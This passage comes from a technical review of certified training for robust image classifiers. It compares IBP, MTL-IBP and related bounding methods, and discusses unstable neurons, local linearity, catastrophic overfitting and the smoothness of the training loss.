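| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 | 57.28 |
| TAPS | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 | 62.62 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 | 65.56 |
| STAPS | 0.72 | 30.92 | 64.21 | 66.09 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 | 67.69 |

For the IBP-trained network, at most 56.10 per cent of the images can be robust, and IBP, the verifier that needs the least compute, proves 54.22 per cent. For the MTL-IBP network, IBP proves only 0.62 per cent, while MN-BaB proves 64.41 per cent. High tightness therefore makes robustness easy to prove where it exists, but a network can be robust without it. The six methods rank in exactly the opposite order under IBP and MN-BaB.

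Less tight networks are harder to certify. Certifying the full test set took about 75 hours for the MTL-IBP network and left 3.28 per cent of images undecided, compared with about 36 hours and 0.11 per cent for the IBP network. For the PGD-trained network, which has an adversarial accuracy of 72.41 per cent, MN-BaB failed on all of the first ten images tested. Mao, Müller and their co-authors had noticed that even COLT and IBP-R, which use little or no interval training, produce networks about ten times tighter than PGD does, and they suggest that a slight increase in tightness may help certification. Another possible explanation for these differences is the number of unstable neurons.

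De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes how earlier methods trained networks on the same bounds later used to certify them. This reduced the compute needed for verification but also lowered ordinary accuracy considerably. Newer losses that mix in adversarial examples strike a better balance because they leave the hard cases to branch-and-bound.

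The choice between complete verifiers hardly matters any more. MN-BaB and OVAL disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and on 9 at 8/255. How much the choice between a fast verifier and a complete one matters depends on the radius. Kaulen and colleagues ranked the networks on each method's trade-off curve by certified accuracy, once with fast linear bounds and once with a complete verifier. At 8/255, where training makes networks tight, the rank correlations were between 0.84 and 1. At 2/255 they were lower, and only 0.33 for MTL-IBP, though each correlation is based on about a dozen networks or fewer.

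Kaulen and colleagues would like the field to aim for networks that take little compute to verify. They found that cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left their CIFAR-10 curves unchanged, so shorter limits seem harmless for comparing methods. But giving up branch-and-bound altogether would change the ranking at 2/255, where the network with the most certified images would come last.

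## How smooth the loss is around each input

Branch-and-bound verifiers split the problem at unstable neurons, and gradient attacks can move in the wrong direction where those neurons switch. In CTBench, Mao and colleagues use the share of unstable neurons to measure fragmentation, the division of the region around an image into many linear pieces. They conclude that certified training makes a network smoother around its inputs. This measure supports part of that conclusion, but smoothness also depends on how steep the pieces are and how sharply they meet.

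### Folds and how to count them

Each neuron that switches inside the box adds a fold, a boundary between linear pieces where the slope changes. Take a single input $x$ that can move between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, and two neurons:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.3),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.05).$$

The first neuron receives values between $-0.4$ and $-0.2$, so it stays off and adds no fold. The second receives values between $-0.15$ and $0.05$ and switches on at $x=0.05$. The sum of the two neurons is zero up to that point and then rises with slope 1, which makes two linear pieces. One of the two neurons is therefore unstable. At a radius of 0.4, both neurons would switch, giving three pieces.

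With one input, $k$ folds make $k+1$ pieces. With many inputs the folds can cross, so $k$ unstable neurons in one layer can make up to $2^k$ pieces if $k$ is no larger than the number of inputs. The share of unstable neurons is therefore a proxy for the number of pieces.

Finding the exact share is NP-complete, so Mao and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. For every input value, draw a random number from a standard normal distribution and clip it to lie between $-1$ and $1$.
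2. Multiply these numbers by $\epsilon$ and add them to the image.
3. Run the perturbed image through the network and record which neurons are on.
4. Do this 50 times.
5. Count a neuron as unstable if it is on in some of the records and off in others, and divide by the total number of neurons.

Sampling gives a lower bound on the number of unstable neurons, because every recorded switch is real but 50 samples can miss others. Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives an upper bound. It flags every neuron whose interval includes both negative and positive values, and only these neurons can switch. The intervals are usually too wide, so IBP also flags some stable neurons.

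The lower bound can be far too low. Clipping puts about a third of the input values at the edge of their range, but in random directions, so their effects largely cancel. If a neuron takes input from a 3-by-3 patch in three colours, 27 values in all, with weights of equal size, the worst perturbation moves its input about seven times as far as a typical sample and about three times as far as the most extreme of 50 samples. For a neuron with equal weights on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the worst perturbation moves its input 77 times as far as a typical sample. Mao and colleagues point out that the estimate converges to the true share with enough samples, but 50 is very few in so many dimensions. The estimate is most reliable where the IBP bound is only slightly higher.

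### Unstable neurons in certified networks

Mao and colleagues took MNIST networks trained for a radius of 0.1 or 0.3 and evaluated each at both radii. Standard training produced the most unstable neurons, and adversarial and certified training both greatly reduced their share. At the radius each network was trained for, the certified networks had significantly fewer unstable neurons than the adversarially trained ones. At 0.1, the IBP network had about a third as many as the EDAC network. The CIFAR-10 results were consistent with this.

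A larger radius did not always reduce fragmentation further with either kind of training. This is less surprising given that the actual training radii were 0.2 and 0.3.

The true difference between certified and adversarial training is probably larger than the sampled one, because sampling can miss unstable neurons. IBP bounds limit how many it can have missed in certified networks, but they are very loose for adversarially trained networks, where it could have missed many more. The L1 penalty is unlikely to explain the threefold difference, since EDAC's penalty was five times that used in IBP training. The warm-up regulariser is harder to rule out as an explanation, because only the certified networks had it.

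For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues give both bounds on the share of unstable neurons:

| Training method | Lower bound from sampling (%) | Upper bound from IBP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97 | 1.26 |
| TAPS | 1.00 | 1.68 |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.16 | 1.69 |
| STAPS | 1.32 | 2.64 |
| SABR | 1.37 | 2.82 |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53 | 3.42 |

They describe the sampled share as very close to the IBP bound for certified networks. This is fair for IBP training, but for STAPS, SABR and MTL-IBP the IBP bound (the upper bound) is at least twice the sampled share (the lower bound). These three networks certainly have more unstable neurons than the IBP network, because their lower bounds exceed its upper bound. The others' ranges overlap too much for a full ranking.

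Among these six networks, less fragmentation does not mean higher certified accuracy. The IBP network has both the lowest certified accuracy and the lowest bounds on its share of unstable neurons, while the MTL-IBP network has the highest of both. The bounds are low for all six, though, and a complete verifier can evidently handle a network in which two or three per cent of neurons are unstable.

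### Fewer branches for the verifier

A verifier can replace a neuron that is always off with zero, and one that is always on with its own input. Neither needs a case split. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, tested how much this matters by training for it directly. To the loss of an adversarially trained network they added the penalty

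$$-\tanh(1+u\,l)$$

for each neuron, where $l$ and $u$ are lower and upper bounds on its input. If both bounds have the same sign, the product $ul$ is positive and the penalty is low. If the interval straddles zero, the product is negative and the penalty rises.

They then compared MNIST networks that differed only in the weight of this penalty. A strong penalty reduced the number of unstable neurons by 84 per cent and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered test accuracy by one percentage point. Milder penalties made verification 4 to 13 times faster and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. This is much better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between training methods, which differ in many ways at once.

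A network can become faster to verify without becoming more robust. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the penalty raised the share of images proved robust within 120 seconds from 7.09 to 20.27 per cent. Accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 31.28 to 26.78 per cent, and natural accuracy from 50.69 to 40.45 per cent. The network was probably robust on fewer images, but the verifier could prove robustness for a much larger share of them.

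Factors other than the number of unstable neurons also slow a verifier. Before adding the penalty on unstable neurons, Xiao and colleagues used an L1 penalty and removed weights close to zero to reduce the number of variables the verifier had to handle. For an adversarially trained MNIST network without these steps, the verifier proved robustness for 19 of the first 100 images, with a limit of one hour per image. With these steps, it proved robustness for 89.13 per cent of the full test set, with a limit of two minutes per image. In CTBench, the PGD networks have both looser bounds and more unstable neurons than the certified ones, and the results do not show how much each contributes to the failure to certify them.

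CNN5, a five-layer relative of CNN7, has about 90,000 ReLUs when it processes a CIFAR-10 image. If one per cent of them are unstable, that is about 900 neurons and $2^{900}$ cases, far too many to check. Verifiers still finish because the bounds often settle a case early, and because fixing one neuron can make others stable. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes a verifier that uses the second effect by looking for neurons that are unstable over the whole box but stable in the part under examination. The share of unstable neurons therefore determines the worst case but gives only a rough idea of the actual running time.

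### Steepness, curvature and linearity

Having few unstable neurons is weaker evidence that the loss is smooth. A neuron that is always off counts as stable, so shutting neurons down can lower a network's fragmentation. The number of unstable neurons also doesn't depend on how steep the pieces are or how much the slope changes where they meet.

Two other measures capture what is missing. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it, anywhere in the box. It measures steepness. Local linearity is about how well the slope at the image predicts the loss elsewhere in the box. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, measure departures from it with the linearity approximation error

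$$\xi = \big|\,\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\langle\delta,\nabla_x\ell(x)\rangle\,\big|,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\delta$ is the perturbation. The last term is the change that a straight line would predict.

Three one-neuron functions on $[-0.1,0.1]$ show that these measures can give completely conflicting results. To keep the arithmetic simple, each function in the table stands in for the loss, with $x=0$ and $\delta=0.1$.

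| Function | Unstable neurons | Linearity error | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ | 0 of 1 | 0 | 100 |
| $0.01\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.05)$ | 1 of 1 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| $100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.05)$ | 1 of 1 | 5 | 100 |

The first function has no folds, but a tiny perturbation changes its output greatly. The second has a fold that makes almost no difference. The second and third have the same number of unstable neurons, so they are equally fragmented by that measure, but their linearity errors differ by a factor of 10,000.

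Another complication is that the loss curves even within a single linear piece of a piecewise linear network. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the correct logit minus the wrong one. If $m$ changes with slope $a$ along some direction, the second derivative of the loss in that direction can reach $a^2/4$, so a steep network can have a strongly curved loss within one piece.

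Li and Yu bound the change in the loss by the linearity error plus the change predicted by the gradient, so a bound on both terms also bounds the local Lipschitz constant, a measure of steepness. They expect training that reduces the linearity error to lower the Lipschitz constant too. This is plausible but not guaranteed, since the first function in the table has no linearity error but a Lipschitz constant of 100.

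Several studies have measured Lipschitz constants for other kinds of robust network. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021) notes that naturally trained networks usually have very large global Lipschitz bounds, which is why one branch of certified training penalises the constant directly. In *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021), every estimation method it compared gave lower values for PGD-trained MNIST networks than for standard ones. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) estimates Lipschitz constants over regions of increasing size around the same inputs, for a standard network and one trained with a gradient penalty, and compares them with the failure rate under attack at each size. This design would suit certified networks well. None of these comparisons includes a network trained with IBP.

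Interval bounds give some direct evidence for IBP-trained networks. The IBP loss is an upper bound on the loss anywhere in the box, and cross-entropy cannot fall below zero, so the loss cannot vary by more than the IBP loss within the box. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) report average IBP losses for CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 of 1.92 when the network is trained with IBP and about 979,000 when it is trained with a ten-step PGD attack (PGD-10). The IBP-trained network's loss is therefore provably rather flat. The PGD-10 figure does not show that the other network's loss is steep, because the bound is so loose for such a network.

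Much of the flatness seems to come from predictions that are never very confident. A network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of $\ln 10\approx 2.30$ everywhere. The IBP loss of 1.92 is not far below that, and at a radius of 24/255 it was 2.22.

### One-step attacks and catastrophic overfitting

If the loss were exactly linear over the box, a single gradient would give the worst perturbation. Every input value would move by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the loss would rise by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) attack takes this one step. The smoother the loss, the closer FGSM should come to a multi-step attack such as PGD.

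Mao and colleagues consider their fragmentation results consistent with the common use of one-step attacks in certified training. Their own tuning partly supports this, as MTL-IBP did best with a single attack step in every setting except CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where its interval loss had the smallest weight. Smoothness does not explain why more steps lowered certified accuracy, because extra steps should make little difference on a smooth loss. Kaulen and colleagues found that the number of attack steps was among the hyperparameters that most affected SABR's accuracy, so a weak attack is not always as good as a strong one, even in certified training.

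Without interval bounds, one-step training can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network's accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to about zero, often within one pass over the data, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. This happens because FGSM always moves the input to a corner of the box. On a curved loss surface, the loss can be low at that corner but high at points on the way there. Training can then lower the loss at the corner by bending the surface, without making the network robust.

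Li and Yu give a typical example on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. A network trained with FGSM had 78.4 per cent accuracy under FGSM but 0.0 per cent under a 50-step PGD attack. Its linearity error jumped when its accuracy under PGD collapsed. The error stayed negligible throughout training with TRADES, an adversarial training method that here used ten attack steps. When Li and Yu added the linearity error to the loss, one-step training reached 49.6 per cent accuracy under PGD, compared with 49.0 for TRADES, and took 1.5 minutes per pass over the data instead of 13.2. TRADES was still more accurate under AutoAttack, with 46.4 per cent against 44.3.

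In *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, Sivashankar and Selvam (2022) conclude that high local linearity is probably sufficient to prevent catastrophic overfitting but not necessary. They trained a small five-layer network with FGSM at 16/255 and measured local linearity by the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. Robustness kept rising after local linearity had fallen considerably. It declined later, then recovered while local linearity was close to zero. When they added a penalty that kept the gradients aligned, robustness didn't decline at all. Their network was much smaller than those in most of this research, and they tested on only 1,000 images, so the result is mainly a reason not to treat the loss of local linearity and catastrophic overfitting as the same thing.

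### Interval bounds as a safeguard

The 2023 work on expressive losses, which introduced MTL-IBP, mostly used a one-step attack and reported good certified accuracy. Since certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack, those networks cannot have overfitted catastrophically. The attack might have worked just as well on its own, so De Palma and colleagues trained CNN7 with only the one-step attack and compared it with the best published network trained with an interval loss. The figures are accuracy under AutoAttack in per cent.

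| Setting | One-step attack alone | Best with interval loss |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1 | 83.84 ± 39.02 | 98.48 |
| MNIST 0.3 | 0.00 | 94.02 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 74.46 ± 0.44 | 69.33 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 0.00 | 36.50 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | 28.92 ± 0.17 | 28.46 |

The comparison is between an average of five runs and the best of several networks, but this hardly matters when one of the results is zero. At the two largest radii for these datasets, the weak attack is usable only with the interval loss. At the small CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet radii, training did not fail without it, and the network without interval bounds was slightly or clearly more robust to attack. The published CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 were trained with a multi-step attack anyway.

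Research on catastrophic overfitting normally uses deeper networks and shorter training than this, which makes interval bounds much harder to apply. The usual network is PreActResNet18, an 18-layer network with shortcuts between layers. Before training, at a radius of 24/255, its average IBP loss is about $2.2\times10^{16}$, compared with $8.7\times10^{5}$ for CNN7. If MTL-IBP's weight on the IBP loss is large enough to have an effect later in training, the total loss explodes at the start, but a weight small enough to prevent this makes the interval term negligible as soon as the boxes shrink.

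Exp-IBP avoids this by multiplying the adversarial and IBP losses instead of adding them:

$$L_{\text{Exp-IBP}} = L_{\text{adv}}^{\,1-\alpha}\; L_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}.$$

Exp-IBP takes a weighted average of the adversarial and IBP losses on a logarithmic scale. With an adversarial loss of 2, an IBP loss of $10^{16}$ and $\alpha=0.02$, Exp-IBP gives about 4.1, whereas MTL-IBP with the same $\alpha$ gives $2\times10^{14}$. Halving the IBP loss lowers Exp-IBP by the same percentage whatever the IBP loss's size, so the pressure towards narrow boxes lasts throughout training. When De Palma and colleagues tuned both losses to maximise the accuracy IBP could certify on PreActResNet18 at 8/255, Exp-IBP reached almost 20 per cent and MTL-IBP a negligible amount.

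They also propose a cheaper penalty, ForwAbs, which approximates the width of the boxes. It starts with the width at the first layer and multiplies by the absolute weights of each later layer:

$$\bar\delta^{1}=2\epsilon\,|W^1|\mathbf 1,\qquad \bar\delta^{k}=|W^k|\,\bar\delta^{k-1}.$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The penalty added to the adversarial loss is the sum of the final widths times a coefficient $\lambda$. These are the widths IBP would compute if every ReLU were on, so they are never smaller than the actual IBP widths. Computing them takes one pass through the network, while IBP takes about two. A strong L1 penalty on the weights did not reduce the IBP loss by a comparable amount, so ForwAbs does more than make the weights small.

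Both methods restrict how far the outputs can move anywhere in the box, including at points the attack never visits, so the loss has less room to rise between the image and the corner. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training collapsed about halfway through at a radius of 8/255 and by the third pass over the data at 24/255. MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP and ForwAbs all prevented the collapse at both radii. De Palma and colleagues used the test set to choose the coefficients, so the experiment shows that these methods can prevent collapse, but not how well they would work with settings fixed in advance.

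They then repeated the test at 24/255 with every ReLU replaced by SoftPlus, a smooth curve of similar shape. FGSM training collapsed again, and the same three methods prevented it. A SoftPlus network has no folds, so folds cannot be necessary for catastrophic overfitting. Curvature is the more likely cause, and counting unstable neurons would not have detected it.

The more realistic experiments start from N-FGSM, a one-step attack that first adds strong random noise to the image and fails only at larger radii. On PreActResNet18 at 24/255, average accuracy under AutoAttack was 13.67 per cent for Exp-IBP and 12.92 for ForwAbs. A five-step attack (PGD-5) gave 12.39 and PGD-10 gave 15.83. The lead over PGD-5 is within the variation between runs. The methods did relatively better on shallower networks. On CNN5, where the IBP loss before training is only about 11,000, Exp-IBP reached 15.26 per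 cent, about the same as PGD-10 at 15.28.

The results were less encouraging on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the three methods prevented collapse at 20/255 and above but considerably reduced robustness at smaller radii. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, N-FGSM alone did not collapse, but adding MTL-IBP's interval loss caused collapse at 12/255. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the sensitivity of the MTL-IBP loss on deep networks. They also compared the methods with ELLE, which directly penalises departures from local linearity. On CIFAR-10 at 20/255 and above, the interval methods were as good or better. On CIFAR-100, ELLE was clearly better at every radius and preserved more natural accuracy on average. These results suggest that using narrow boxes is a cruder way to keep the loss well behaved than penalising non-linearity directly, and it seems to need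 a network with more capacity.

### When IBP training beats a ten-step attack

With CNN7 and a longer schedule of 160 passes over the data, IBP training without any attack becomes competitive. De Palma and colleagues tuned Exp-IBP and ForwAbs for accuracy under AutoAttack. Each table cell gives AutoAttack accuracy followed by natural accuracy, both in per cent and averaged over five runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 8/255 | CIFAR-10 16/255 | CIFAR-10 24/255 | CIFAR-100 24/255 |
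|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 29.43 / 39.37 | 21.72 / 31.65 | 16.73 / 23.51 | 3.78 / 7.29 |
| Exp-IBP | 38.44 / 76.30 | 20.72 / 31.30 | 14.79 / 23.03 | 3.25 / 6.85 |
| ForwAbs | 37.92 / 74.26 | 17.61 / 46.54 | 14.39 / 30.15 | 4.31 / 16.85 |
| PGD-10 | 40.14 / 77.07 | 21.13 / 58.44 | 15.14 / 39.99 | 6.15 / 23.56 |
| PGD-5 | 37.32 / 79.81 | 18.19 / 64.07 | 11.47 / 49.31 | 5.52 / 28.53 |
| N-FGSM | 37.76 / 77.28 | 7.13 / 62.38 | 0.23 / 57.46 | 0.02 / 29.07 |

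De Palma and colleagues state that pure IBP outperforms PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 from 16/255 upwards. The evidence is good at 24/255, where the 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap (16.73 ± 0.43 for IBP and 15.14 ± 0.46 for PGD-10). At 16/255 they overlap considerably (21.72 ± 0.68 and 21.13 ± 0.60), so a tie is a safer reading. IBP training also takes less time than PGD-10, and IBP can prove nearly all of the resulting robustness (16.56 of the 16.73 per cent at 24/255).

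At 24/255, the IBP network has 1.6 points more robust accuracy than the PGD-10 network but 16.5 points less natural accuracy. It classifies fewer than a quarter of unperturbed images correctly, compared with a tenth for random guessing. No method in the table does well at this radius, which lets every pixel value change by more than 9 per cent of the full range. At 8/255, the standard large radius for CIFAR-10, IBP's robust accuracy is almost 11 points below PGD-10's, and its natural accuracy is about half of PGD-10's.

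At 8/255 a small amount of interval training works much better than pure IBP. Exp-IBP with $\alpha=0.005$ trained on a one-step attack and beat PGD-5 by about a point, though it was behind PGD-10. IBP could not certify the Exp-IBP network on any test image. The network's average IBP loss was about 49,000, compared with 1.92 for the IBP network, but this was a twentieth of the loss for PGD-10. At this radius, narrowing the boxes somewhat evidently improved robustness to attack, even though they were still too wide for IBP to prove anything.

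## How smooth the training loss is over the weights

### Two surfaces

The previous section was about how the loss changes with the input when the weights are fixed. Training changes the weights on a fixed set of images, so the relevant surface here is the loss as a function of the weights. Both surfaces are called the "loss landscape", but evidence that one is smooth is not evidence about the other.

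A model with a single weight shows how smoothness in the input and smoothness in the weights can differ. Let the loss be $wx$ for $x$ in $[-\epsilon,\epsilon]$. For a fixed $w$, the loss is linear in $x$. The worst-case loss over the interval is $\epsilon|w|$, which has a kink at $w=0$, where the most damaging input switches from one end of the interval to the other. The slope jumps by $2\epsilon$ there, so a larger $\epsilon$ makes the kink sharper. The function $w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.05)$ shows the opposite case, since it has a kink in $x$ but is linear in $w$.

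Adversarial training seems to have opposite effects on the two surfaces. It reduces the share of unstable neurons around an input, but Yamada, Kanai and colleagues found in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) that it sharpens the loss over the weights for logistic regression. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) extends the analysis of a simple model to nonlinear classifiers. Their worst-case loss changes gradually with the weights, but its gradient can jump by an amount that grows with the perturbation radius.

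In certified training, the loss surface over the weights also depends on the method used to compute the bounds, so the same network has a different surface under IBP than under a more precise method.

### The paradox of certified training

The bounding methods differ mainly in the shape they use to enclose an unstable ReLU, meaning one whose input $z$ ranges from $l<0$ to $u>0$. This shape is called a relaxation.

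- IBP encloses the output in the interval $[0,u]$.
- hBox uses the same interval for unstable neurons but keeps exact linear expressions for everything else, so terms can cancel.
- DeepZ encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines of slope $\lambda=u/(u-l)$.
- CROWN keeps DeepZ's upper line. Its lower line is either $0$ or $z$, whichever leaves the smaller area.
- CROWN-IBP (R) is the mix of IBP and CROWN bounds behind CROWN-IBP training, without the original method's gradual switch to pure IBP bounds.

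Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained networks with each relaxation and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. They measured tightness on one normally trained MNIST network by plotting the percentage of images each relaxation could certify at radii up to 0.07 and computing the area under the curve, which can be at most 7. Tightness in this sense is a property of the bounding method, unlike propagation tightness, which is a property of the network. The last four columns show certified accuracy in per cent, at a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets.

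| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 74.0 | 86.8 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 57.0 | 83.7 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | no | 70.5 | 75.4 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 64.2 | 69.8 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 57.3 | 70.2 | 23.4 | out of memory |

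IBP, the loosest relaxation, scores highest in every column. This result is reliable on the convolutional MNIST network, where IBP averaged 86.1 per cent over ten random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.56. It is less reliable on the fully connected network, where IBP's 74.0 per cent was the best of ten seeds and their mean of 70.7 is about the same as CROWN-IBP (R)'s single run. With the learning rate doubled, IBP reached only 61.1 per cent on the fully connected network, while CROWN-IBP (R) reached 70.3.

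The paradox also depends on the radius. At a radius of 0.1 on the fully connected network, DeepZ certified 92.5 per cent and IBP 89.5 per cent. Jovanović and colleagues note that the paradox rarely appears at such small radii.

They also prove that with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter relaxation could never do worse, because it certifies at least as many images at the weights where the looser one certifies the most. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, and it certifies 86.8 per cent of images on the IBP-trained convolutional network. Training with hBox reached only 83.7 per cent, so it failed to find weights that were better for hBox.

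### Bounds that jump

One possible reason is discontinuity, meaning that a tiny change in the weights can make the bound jump. Jovanović and colleagues illustrate it with

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)+1,\qquad x\in[-1,1].$$

The neuron's input ranges from $w-1$ to $w+1$. For $w$ between $-1$ and $0$, CROWN uses $0$ as the lower line, which gives $y\ge 1$. Just above $w=0$ it switches to the line $z$, and the lower bound becomes $(w-1)+1=w$. The bound drops from 1 to 0 as $w$ passes zero, although the true minimum of $y$ is 1 on both sides. At $w=0.1$ the bound has slope $+1$, so a gradient step to raise it increases $w$, away from the much higher bound of 1 just left of zero.

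hBox jumps for a different reason. Subtract two identical neurons, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)$, and the answer is always 0. While the neurons are unstable, hBox treats them as independent and gets a lower bound of $-(1+w)$, which approaches $-2$ as $w$ approaches 1. At $w=1$ both neurons become permanently on, the exact expressions cancel, and the bound leaps to 0. IBP stays at $-2$, so hBox jumps exactly where it becomes tighter than IBP.

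The IBP loss is continuous in the weights because it consists of sums, products and ReLUs, which are all continuous. The DeepZ loss is also continuous, because its slope $\lambda$ tends to 1 as $l$ approaches zero and to 0 as $u$ approaches zero, so its relaxation of the ReLU approaches the exact line in both cases.

Jovanović and colleagues also added jumps to IBP. Before each ReLU they widened the interval, either by a constant $\omega$ or by an amount between 0 and $\omega$ that jumps $F$ times per unit as the bound moves. With $\omega=1$ on the convolutional MNIST network, certified accuracy was 80.0 per cent with the constant widening. With jumps, it was 81.8 per cent at $F=1$, 79.0 at $F=300$ and 57.0 at $F=1000$. With $\omega=0.01$ the jumps did no harm. These results suggest that large, frequent jumps hurt training, although some of the damage may come from very large gradients, because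 raising $F$ also makes the bound steeper between jumps, by a factor of $1+\omega F$.

### Gradients that change too fast

A continuous loss can still be hard to minimise if its gradient changes a lot within one step. For example, the loss $\tfrac{c}{2}w^2$ has gradient $cw$. If gradient descent starts at $w=1$ with a learning rate of 0.1 and $c=1$, the first step moves $w$ to 0.9 and the gradient falls from 1 to 0.9. If $c=25$, the step overshoots the minimum and moves $w$ to $-1.5$, the gradient changes from 25 to $-37.5$, and the loss more than doubles.

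*Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) measured this kind of non-smoothness in three ways: how much the loss varies along the gradient direction, and the distance and the angle between the gradients of consecutive steps. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CAP (a method equivalent to DeepZ) and the pure form of CROWN-IBP were both less smooth than IBP. They began with lower losses, as tighter bounds should (0.85 for CAP and 1.20 for CROWN-IBP, compared with 1.64 for IBP), but lost the advantage as the radius grew during training.

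Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the form of the bound. A linear relaxation bounds each output by $g\cdot x+b$, where $g$ and $b$ depend on the weights. When $g$ changes between steps, the gradient of the loss also changes. IBP's bounds are constants, so $g=0$ and this source of instability is absent.

They then built a method meant to be both tight and smooth. It uses IBP for the hidden layers and chooses the slopes of the final lower lines with one gradient step, which tends to set many of them to zero. The table gives the certified accuracy (%) of each method on a small CIFAR-10 network, computed with that method's own bounds.

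| Radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP (pure form) | CAP | Lee and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 44.61 | 49.85 | 51.50 | 50.58 |
| 4/255 | 37.20 | 35.53 | 38.12 | 38.48 |
| 8/255 | 29.05 | 24.63 | 26.98 | 30.30 |
| 16/255 | 21.74 | 15.58 | 17.93 | 22.13 |

The tight methods perform better than IBP at a perturbation size of 2/255 but worse from 8/255 upwards, while the new method performs well throughout. A variant with all the uncertain slopes set to zero had a smoother loss but looser bounds, and it performed worse, so smoothness alone was not enough. The results are consistent with smoothness improving performance, but they don't isolate its effect, because the new method also differs from IBP in tightness.

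### Sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues use "sensitivity" to describe how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the weights. They shift the first layer's weights by $\delta$ along the gradient and write the output bounds as a ratio of two polynomials in $\delta$. The sensitivity is the highest degree that can occur.

The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+\delta)$ with $x\in[-1,1]$ gives the idea, although here $\delta$ shifts a constant and not a weight. IBP's lower bound is 0 for every $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$. DeepZ's is

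$$\lambda l=\frac{(1+\delta)(\delta-1)}{2}=-\frac{1-\delta^2}{2},$$

a curve instead of a line. When the weights themselves change, the denominator $u-l$ changes too and the bound becomes a fraction. The next layer adds up $M$ such fractions, and putting them over a common denominator multiplies the degree by $M$. For a five-layer network with 400 neurons per layer, the formula for DeepZ and CROWN gives a degree of more than $10^{12}$. For IBP and hBox the degree is 1 at any depth.

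High-degree functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. But the enormous number is only an upper limit, and most of the terms could be negligible.

In the table of relaxations, hBox is discontinuous but has low sensitivity, while DeepZ is continuous but highly sensitive. Both do worse than IBP, which suggests that either defect can hurt performance. But the labels don't predict how the other methods rank. CROWN-IBP (R) has both defects and still beats hBox and DeepZ in three of the four columns. Jovanović and colleagues modified the relaxations to repair one defect at a time, but this often made another property worse. No modified version beat IBP.

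### Smoothing the training loss

If the surface is to blame, smoothing it should let the tighter bounds win. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by replacing the loss at each set of weights with its average over random nearby weights:

$$L_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,L(\theta+\eta).$$

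The noise is added to the weights, whereas randomised smoothing adds it to the inputs. The averaged loss is continuous and differentiable everywhere, even if $L$ has jumps. In the CROWN example above, averaging with $\sigma=0.1$ changes the slope at $w=0.1$ from $+1$ to about $-1.6$, because some nearby weights lie left of zero, where the bound is higher. A gradient step now moves in the right direction. If $\sigma$ is too large, averaging flattens the surface and removes good minima as well as bad ones.

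No one can compute this average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues used two estimates. PGPE draws random perturbations $\eta_i$, evaluates the loss on both sides of the current weights, and combines the differences:

$$\nabla L_\sigma(\theta)\;\propto\;\sum_i \eta_i\,\big(L(\theta+\eta_i)-L(\theta-\eta_i)\big).$$

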